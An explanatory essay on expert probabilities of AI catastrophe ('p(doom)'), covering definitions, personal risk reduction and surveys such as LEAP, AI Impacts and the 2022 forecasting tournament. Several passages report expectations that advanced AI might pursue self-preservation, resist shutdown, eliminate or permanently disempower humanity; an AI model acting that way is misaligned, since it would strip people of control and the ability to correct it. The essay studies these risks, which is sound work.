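# Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe, and whether they should move individuals to act

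## The different probabilities behind "the chance of doom"

People who worry about artificial intelligence use the term p(doom) for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad permanent outcome. Such figures reached a wide public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote a post putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced the post.

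A statement such as "I put it above 10%" is hard to interpret unless the listener knows which outcome "it" refers to, by what date, and whether the speaker assumes that people will keep trying to prevent it. Even then, the listener knows only how likely the speaker thinks the catastrophe is. Someone deciding whether to change career or where to donate also needs to know how much one person's effort would change that likelihood.

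### Credence in something that can happen only once

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It is not a frequency. As the FAQ entry *What is "p(doom)"?* explains, someone with a p(doom) of 20% is not claiming that doom has happened in 20% of some set of past cases, and no such set exists.

The number can still have a meaning, and the usual way to give it one is by comparison. Take an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red, and offer someone a choice: a prize if she draws a red ball, or the same prize if a certain party wins the next election. If she prefers the urn, her credence in that result is below 10%. Add or remove red balls until she no longer cares which bet she holds, and the share of red balls is her credence. That particular election will happen once, and she has a credence in it all the same. (For human extinction the prize would be worthless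 to the winner, so she has to compare how confident she is and leave the betting out.)

A better objection is that estimates of AI catastrophe have no historical data or standard method behind them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that they rest only on theoretical argument and judgement about events that have never occurred. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, gives 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is making "a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). This is a good reason to ignore the difference between 10% and 13%, but it does not show that Hinton lacks a credence, or that one in a million would be just as reasonable. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) adds that people inside an AI laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as something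 like an aircraft's failure rate.

Events won't settle who was right either. If no catastrophe occurs, the person who gave it a 10% chance and the person who gave it 0.1% will both have thought that result more likely. Researchers can check a forecaster's record over many questions, so some studies recruit superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. It is unclear whether skill at questions that resolve within a year or two carries over to predictions about 2100.

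Credences also differ in how much they reflect other people's opinions. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their reasoning alone; an all-things-considered credence is what they believe after giving weight to the views of others. Moving from the first to the second can be awkward. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports being more hopeful than most specialists about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their builders intend. He suspects he is more hopeful because he does not understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws. But he leaves his estimate unchanged, since he gives about equal weight to the specialists on one side and to ordinary AI experts and common sense on the other. Someone else might say 20% purely out of deference to a friend at a laboratory.

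### Which outcome, by when, and on what condition

Human extinction is the narrowest outcome people have in mind. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the term literally, to mean that no living member of the species remains. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. An argument that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain why scattered populations, some barely dependent on modern infrastructure, would all die out.

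Existential catastrophe includes human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains that people who study these risks want a wider notion than extinction because the loss might be of similar size even if humanity survives. Her examples include a nuclear war after which survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, and an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the whole world. Greaves also observes that someone living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it would be permanent, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened.

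An existential catastrophe could take the form of permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose meaningful influence over the long-run course of civilisation and have no realistic way of regaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people might remain numerous and prosperous throughout, as they hand over one decision after another to systems that seemed to decide better. Even people who use the word "doom" daily disagree about whether it covers this outcome. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, one participant holds that existential risk properly includes even moderate permanent disempowerment, against the view that most people mean something much worse than humanity missing its speculative full potential.

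A global catastrophe, in the forecasting studies that use the term, is the death of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. With about eight billion people alive that is upwards of 800 million deaths, and humanity could still recover. The relation to existential catastrophe runs through a sum, adapted here from the accounting in Sienicki and Sienicki:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(global catastrophe) × P(it becomes existential, given that it happens) + P(existential catastrophe without a global catastrophe)

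The last term is where a bloodless disempowerment belongs. A survey that counts deaths will miss it entirely.

Alexander's p(doom) would more than double on the broad definition, without any change in what he expects to happen. He puts it at 20%, which is also the chance he gives that the first AI systems too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If humanity escapes that, he gives a 30% chance that its potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for instance because the systems serve an abhorrent regime. Together, these figures imply a 44% chance of existential catastrophe (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30), though he doesn't give that total himself.

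When people repeat an estimate or a warning, they often blur which outcome it was about. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years, and AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported it accurately. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the same one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Writers now regularly quote Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of extinction beside the 25% chance that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave of things going "really, really badly". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of an irreversible loss of control in which "most people could die", and Semafor reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

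Retellings can also change the date attached to a probability. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* turned Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "this decade", which cut the period from ten years to a little over four at most. Changing the period can change the probability a lot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on a panel put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe, if AI progress is slow, at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The 2100 figure is 25 times the 2030 figure, with the same definition of catastrophe and the same assumption of slow progress.

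The condition "if AI progress is slow" also matters, because the panel's forecasts were roughly five times higher on the assumption of rapid progress. Many conditions are less visible than this one. Alexander says in a footnote that his forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive assume no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research. His risk figures do not make those assumptions. The further 30% includes a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. He thinks his p(doom) is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it once he allows for the possibility of one, and he rounds both to 20%. He also remarks that a pause might mostly postpone the danger, perhaps by centuries, and that a p(doom) with no end date does not fall if the danger is only delayed. A delay that long would greatly reduce an estimate for the next 30 years.

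### Five quantities

The condition that matters most for a decision about effort is how much preventive work the speaker assumes. Once it is explicit, five different quantities come apart:

1. the chance of catastrophe, given all the preventive work that people will in fact do;
2. the chance of catastrophe if nobody did any further preventive work;
3. the reduction due to a whole field, which is the gap between those two chances;
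4. the reduction due to one person;
5. the chance that one person makes things worse.

A stated p(doom) is normally the chance of catastrophe given the efforts people will make to prevent it. Alexander is unusual in also giving something close to the chance without those efforts. He thinks there would be a 50% chance that the first unstoppable AI systems would want to eliminate humanity if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives pushed them, and a 20% chance given the effort companies now make. By his estimates, then, the additional effort lowers the chance by 30 percentage points. This is only a rough guide to what the whole field contributes, because ordinary incentives already lead to some safety work and nobody can say exactly what a world with no preventive effort would look like. It is unclear, for example, whether fixing a product that misbehaves counts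 as prevention or just as selling a product that works. But the difference does show that a low p(doom) may reflect confidence in the people working on the problem, in which case it would be a mistake for them to treat it as a reason to stop.

Alexander estimates a 20-point difference in p(doom) between having a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, and having a mediocre one that the company treats as an afterthought. Dividing those 20 points by the number of people on the team gives an average, which can be far from what any one of them adds. If a given researcher had turned the job down, the company would probably have hired the next candidate, and the loss would be the difference between what the two would contribute. A person who does something nobody else would have done may add much more than the average.

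What is needed for one person is a comparison of two futures. Personal risk reduction is the probability of catastrophe if the person does not do the work, minus the probability if they do:

personal risk reduction = P(catastrophe if the person does not do the work) − P(catastrophe if the person does the work)

Everything else in the two futures is free to respond as it would, including whoever takes the job instead.

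Suppose Ana is considering a career in AI safety. She thinks the chance of existential catastrophe is 20% if she takes it up and 20.001% if she does not. Her personal risk reduction is 0.20001 − 0.20000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. People in the field sometimes measure such changes in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so Ana expects her career to reduce the risk by 10 microdooms. The 20% risk is 20,000 times as large as the reduction she expects to make.

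Suppose Ana reads something alarming and raises her estimate from 20% to 40%. Her personal risk reduction need not double. It might rise if she now thinks the problem is serious but solvable and short of people, or fall nearly to zero if she was alarmed by evidence that the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in time. The only strict link between the two numbers is that she cannot reduce the risk by more than the whole of it. At 20%, that limit is so far above 1 in 100,000 that she learns almost nothing from it.

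Ana's figure of 1 in 100,000 is also a net one. Her work might have a 3 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing one, in which case a small mistake about either number could make the net figure negative. Alexander fears that the most forceful campaigning for a pause in AI development could harden opposition, give the lead to countries that do not pause, or produce a badly designed pause that makes matters worse. He still supports the campaigning, though nervously and with reservations about some of the people in it. A researcher might similarly worry that a safety technique will give a company false confidence. Anyone who counts only the ways their work could help will overstate how much it reduces the risk, even if p(doom) is high.

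Critics call such work a Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to oblige someone to make a real sacrifice. This objection is also about the net figure, so replying that p(doom) is 20% does not answer it.

### Three groups with different evidence

AI researchers, pandemic specialists and animal advocates all have to decide whether to spend their working lives on a very large problem that each of them can affect only a little. Comparing the three groups is useful because they learn different amounts about whether their work is succeeding.

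Pandemic specialists, like AI safety researchers, try to prevent an event that may never come, so a quiet decade is weak evidence that they prevented anything. They can study past outbreaks, but the engineered pathogens that worry many of them have no comparable record. For forecasts about these pathogens, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people, about half of them superforecasters and half subject experts, answered 59 questions about long-run risks. One question was how likely a genetically engineered pathogen is to kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. That threshold is a tenth of the one for a global catastrophe, so the answers aren't directly comparable with forecasts of AI-related global catastrophe.

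Animal advocates try to reduce a harm whose probability is 1, because farmed animals are already suffering in very large numbers. That certainty does not imply that each advocate has a large effect. Advocates need to know how much suffering a campaign removes, and they can observe part of the answer, such as whether a company stops buying eggs from caged hens. It is hard to tell whether the company would have changed without the campaign, and harder to tell what any one campaigner added. The groups may also disagree about what a catastrophe is. Greaves notes that some people think humanity's early extinction would be good on balance, because of what humans do to other species.

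No published survey appears to have asked all three groups for the chance that their own work averts a catastrophe. Some of the available figures come from elicitation, in which a researcher asks a person for a probability using set wording, definitions and response format. Most figures for one person's effect are instead calculations based on an assumed size for the field and an assumed total for what it achieves, and the people whose work they describe may never have believed them.

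## What AI researchers, safety specialists and forecasters answer

When asked how likely an AI catastrophe is, machine-learning researchers, safety specialists and experienced forecasters give typical answers ranging from under 1% in some groups to 25% in others. Some of that range comes from differences in the outcome and date they were asked about. Much of the rest depends on how people came to be in each sample.

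### One panel, two possible worlds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in waves, with AI experts answering alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The institute also measures the forecasts' accuracy when questions resolve soon enough, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe directly, with the usual threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. Forecasters answered on two assumptions about 2030. In the slow world, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid world, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks alike. The median expert gave these probabilities:

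| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The fivefold difference holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than twelve times the slow one. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed matters because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

Each column assumes one world, so an overall probability also depends on how likely each world is. Giving each a 50% chance, and ruling out anything in between, yields 6% by 2100 (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%). The panel's experts may overestimate the likelihood of the slow world. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that the median panel expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories do. Those executives have products to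 sell, so their forecasts are hardly neutral, but they also see new systems before outsiders do.

The institute also asked about global catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow world, AI's share was roughly 30%. Forecasters who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the other dangers were also substantial. The two groups could expect the same events and still report different AI risks, for instance because they classify a pandemic differently when the culprit used an AI system to help design the pathogen.

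Although the panel gave low probabilities of catastrophe, its experts and superforecasters thought a smaller AI disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Forecasters disagreed about how likely the harm is to grow from that size to hundreds of millions of deaths. Some expected smaller disasters to alert governments, which would then impose protections long before deaths approached 10% of humanity. Someone who doubts that governments would react in time could accept the 62% estimate for a smaller disaster and still think the 5% estimate for catastrophe is too low.

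### The safety leaders' higher numbers

People who work on existential risk gave much higher answers in February 2026, ahead of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. The organiser, the Centre for Effective Altruism, is part of a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. It asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?"

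Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the range was 5% to 95%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people said 70% or more, and high answers like these pull the mean above the median.

The question doesn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technological advance, such as nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not call a future disempowerment as long as people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans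 of today's kind remained. The 25% therefore includes outcomes that LEAP's death count omits, and LEAP's figures include disasters that would not count at the summit.

The guest list drew objections as soon as the organisers published the results. One critic called the process circular, saying that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, had them read memos by central figures in that cluster, polled them, and presented the results as what leaders and key thinkers believe. The critic guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. In reply, an organiser agreed that a summit on existential risk selects for people who share that focus, as the write-up had warned. But the organiser thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied, because attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent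 and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any.

The dispute about memos matters mostly for another part of the survey, in which attendees said which problems deserved more resources. A few memos are unlikely to have moved anyone's probability of extinction or disempowerment from 2% to 25%. The guest list is the bigger problem for the risk figure, and the critic and the organiser largely agree about it.

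A broader guest list would not necessarily have lowered the median. A second critic named several schools of thought that the summit might have underrepresented, including academic machine learning, the campaign for a pause in AI development, and the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An attendee estimated that about half the schools on the list were decently represented. More academics would probably have brought the median down. But the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and more people who share their view would have pushed it up. The same critic complained that any gathering of this size mixes a few people who shape the field's thinking with many who don't, so an average over all of them doesn't really represent the leaders' views.

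### Thousands of published AI researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round of a survey that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. For each round, her team contacts people who have published at top AI venues, whatever their views on risk. The team collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

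Portfolio reports that the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

In the question that journalists quote most, respondents estimated how likely it is that future progress in AI ends in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. Each respondent saw one of three versions of this question, and the mean of the 1,489 answers to all three was 18.2%. Of the respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

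These figures look like a sharp rise from the third round, which surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that round. In that round, 1,321 people answered the same general version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

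The median doubled in 14 months while the mean rose by about two points, most likely because people answer in round numbers. If slightly fewer than half say 10% or more, the median may well be 5%, and a few changed answers can move it straight to 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried, but by much less than a doubling, and some of the change could come from different people replying, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

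Concern on this scale is also older than the current generation of AI systems. In 2016, 352 researchers answered the first round, which *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists among its predecessors. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives their median probabilities for five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence: 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance, and 5% for extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. (They add up to only 80% because each is the middle answer for its own outcome.)

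The median does not show how mixed most individual researchers' expectations are. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Most of these people worry more about other problems than about extinction. In the fourth round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio compares this with another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a person can think a catastrophe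 has a small chance of happening and still worry more about other things.

### What lies behind the disagreement

Individual estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has given 99%, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has given less than 1%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated which beliefs go with such different estimates.

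Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, rather than giving probabilities. They then rated their familiarity with some technical terms, read a short text, and rated the nine statements again.

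The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Respondents in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Professions differed widely on some statements, including the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But 77% of all respondents, including many who thought catastrophic risks were overstated, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

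Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Only 21% of the sample knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises.

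The evidence for that explanation is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have led to the knowledge. Field's own experiment counts against the explanation too. Each respondent read one randomly chosen text, either an essay on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Their views barely changed, whichever text they read. A short passage is no substitute for knowing a field, but if unfamiliarity were the main explanation, one would expect a good introduction to have a noticeable effect.

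The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar split when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about "the downfall of humanity", which it defined as advanced AI causing, before 2050, either human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said too little is known to make any estimate.

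Three colleagues at one university have probably talked to each other about this, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who judged separately. Averages also leave out people who decline to give a number, though their firmest view may be that nobody can know. A survey that pays respondents to fill in a box will lead some of these people to give an estimate they would not otherwise have given.

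Other polls don't use probabilities. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% said very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible. In the same poll, 49% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 10% expected it to be extremely bad. These answers can't be converted into a p(doom), because "very plausible" might mean 5% to one researcher and 60% to another.

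### The 2022 tournament

LEAP and the AI Impacts surveys don't require respondents to defend their opinions. The institute behind LEAP tried to get people to debate their estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which it ran from June to October 2022. The participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. For each question, the "domain experts" were those who specialised in that danger.

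The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, compared their reasoning and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined the teams, so that experts and superforecasters now had to persuade each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each mixed team read another team's summary of its forecasts and arguments, and then its members gave their final answers.

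The organisers rewarded accuracy directly only on questions that would resolve within a few years, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. For the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would answer. Participants scored higher the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual answers. The organisers also rewarded well-argued explanations.

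Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to learn how the other side thinks, but it does not reward them for being right about extinction. A participant who alone understood the danger correctly would earn the most by predicting everybody else's mistaken forecasts. The tournament's long-range figures are therefore best read as opinions that people gave after months of discussion.

The domain experts' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, with the same 10% threshold that LEAP later used, was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. For AI-caused extinction, which the organisers defined as a fall in the human population below 5,000, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups did not converge despite the discussion. Individual estimates varied much more than these medians suggest, and the middle 90% of extinction estimates across both groups ranged from about one in a million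 to 37%, excluding seven answers of exactly zero.

Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives an estimate of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. That is 3/12, or 25%, for the domain experts and 0.38/2.13, or about 18%, for the superforecasters. These estimates are rough, because the person with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other. On this reading, the groups had fairly similar views of how bad an AI catastrophe would get once it had killed a tenth of humanity, and disagreed mainly about whether one would happen.

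The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results are a poor guide to current opinion. It is still striking that its AI experts gave 12% without assuming any particular speed of progress, while four years later LEAP's median expert gave 10% even assuming rapid progress. AI experts have not clearly become less worried over those four years, and the AI Impacts figures weakly suggest the opposite. A likelier explanation is that the two projects recruited different kinds of experts. The XPT's organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk.

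### Who enters, whom organisers invite, and who replies

People who think AI may well kill everyone have a much stronger reason to go into AI safety than people who think the idea is silly. Safety specialists would therefore give high numbers even if studying the problem had never changed anyone's mind. They may still be right, just as volcanologists know more about eruptions than other people do, even though they were presumably more interested in volcanoes to begin with. But an outsider cannot attribute the whole gap between 25% at the summit and 10% among published researchers to what the specialists have learned.

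Self-selection into AI research in general may have the opposite effect, because people tend to join fields they have high hopes for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of work on predicting human-level AI, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If they are optimistic about the benefits, their estimates of catastrophe will probably be too low. If they are only optimistic about how soon powerful systems will arrive, their estimates could instead be too high, since people who expect such systems soon often think them more dangerous. Those two views were weakly correlated among the summit's 59 respondents.

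SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes Palisade Research's interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and says he would quit if he did not believe that his work directly reduces the risk. If many people reason as Nanda does, a laboratory's safety staff will consist largely of people who believe that their own work helps. Because of this selection, their confidence is weak evidence that the work does help, just as their p(doom) is weak evidence about the risk.

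Organisers introduce further selection when they decide whom to ask. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and Palisade admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, but given this selection, his view can't be treated as typical of employees. The AI Impacts survey chooses whom to invite much more fairly, but it misses some of the same people. It draws its list from conferences where frontier companies publish less than they used to, and Grace's team thinks that these companies' researchers are probably underrepresented. Nobody knows whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

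People who choose to attend an event can give more extreme answers than an invited group. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked attendees a close variant of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with a median of 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to small changes in the question and two years of AI progress, but also to the kind of person who attends such an event.

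Around 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take its survey, and about 90% did not take part in the following round. If worried researchers reply more often than others, the results will exaggerate how worried the profession is.

In *FAQ*, a set of answers about the survey's methods, Grace argues that this cannot explain the headline result. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but most of them had probably not reached the page that mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The team also paid respondents to try to attract people with no particular interest in the subject.

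Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have filled in the survey out of fear of extinction, and their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject particularly interested them, which is too few to move the median far even if all of them belonged to the AI safety community.

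The mean, which some newspapers quote, is more sensitive to who replied. Suppose the most interested 10% of respondents had given an average answer of 50%. The other 90% would then have averaged about 12%, compared with 16.2% for all respondents.

Grace's check on uninterested respondents covers people who had thought little about the subject and replied anyway. It doesn't cover people who saw the invitation, guessed what the survey would ask and deleted it, and they may differ from those who replied. Grace knows of a few researchers who avoid the survey because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10% of those who don't reply, though she doubts that there are so many. Suppose that 10% of the non-respondents in 2023 were people of this kind, that all of them would have answered zero, and that everyone else resembled the people who replied. The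 refusers would be 8.5% of all the researchers contacted. The median for everyone contacted would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers that AI Impacts received, which according to Grace is still 5%. The mean would fall from 16.2% to about 15%.

Only a much stronger response bias would change the results substantially, and Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher, considered one in the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Christiano asked what would follow if researchers who were concerned about risk were three times as likely to reply as the rest. If p is the true share of concerned researchers, their share among the replies is 3p / (3p + 1 − p), and setting this equal to 0.4 gives a p of about 0.18. Christiano called this a significant revision, but nearly one AI researcher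 in five would still put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

Researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia responded at only 84% of the average rate, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for this would raise the estimates slightly. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted, so their lower response rate cannot have changed the estimates much.

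Critics have also questioned the motives of the people who run the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, whose followers increasingly treat AI as a threat to humanity comparable to nuclear weapons. Grace answers that money for this kind of research has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money goes to respondents. She also reports that invitations with different logos and affiliations get similar response rates, which is some evidence that recognising the sender did not affect whether researchers replied.

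Superforecasters avoid most of these problems because they qualify by their record on short-range questions, regardless of whether they fear AI or hope to build it. But a group chosen for that record may be slow to believe in an event with no precedent, since forecasters who expect things to go on roughly as before do well on most questions that resolve within a year or two. The superforecasters' 0.38% in the tournament would then be too low, while the experts' 3% may be too high because the tournament recruited through existential-risk organisations.

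## How the way of asking changes the answer

Similar people can give very different probabilities for the same catastrophe depending on the wording of the question and the form of the answer. When AI Impacts reworded its extinction question, the average answer moved by only a few percentage points. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds and gave them some unlikely events for comparison, their median fell by a factor of 600,000.

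### Four wordings in one survey

In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. They also asked all respondents about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents answered by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

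| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence has extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

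If humanity dies out because people can't control AI, AI advances have caused its extinction. Answers to the loss-of-control question should therefore be no higher than answers to the general one. But their mean was 3.2 percentage points higher, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The two medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual was inconsistent. Mentioning loss of control probably made extinction seem more likely by giving people a concrete way it could happen. The doubling of the median overstates the effect because many people answer in round numbers.

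Adding a 100-year limit made little difference to the answers. Respondents may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. LEAP's experts gave sharply different figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

The question about high-level machine intelligence has the lowest mean. One might expect it to have the highest, because it tells respondents to assume that such machines will exist, and "extremely bad" could cover disasters less severe than extinction. The mean is most likely low because of the format. Respondents must divide 100% among five outcomes, and someone who would write 50% in a single box may hesitate to take that much away from the other four.

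These differences matter when someone quotes a single figure from the survey. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median researcher sees roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it. In 2023, only the loss-of-control question had a median of 10%. Portfolio reports that in the fourth round the general question also had a median of 10%, and Scher was most likely quoting that figure.

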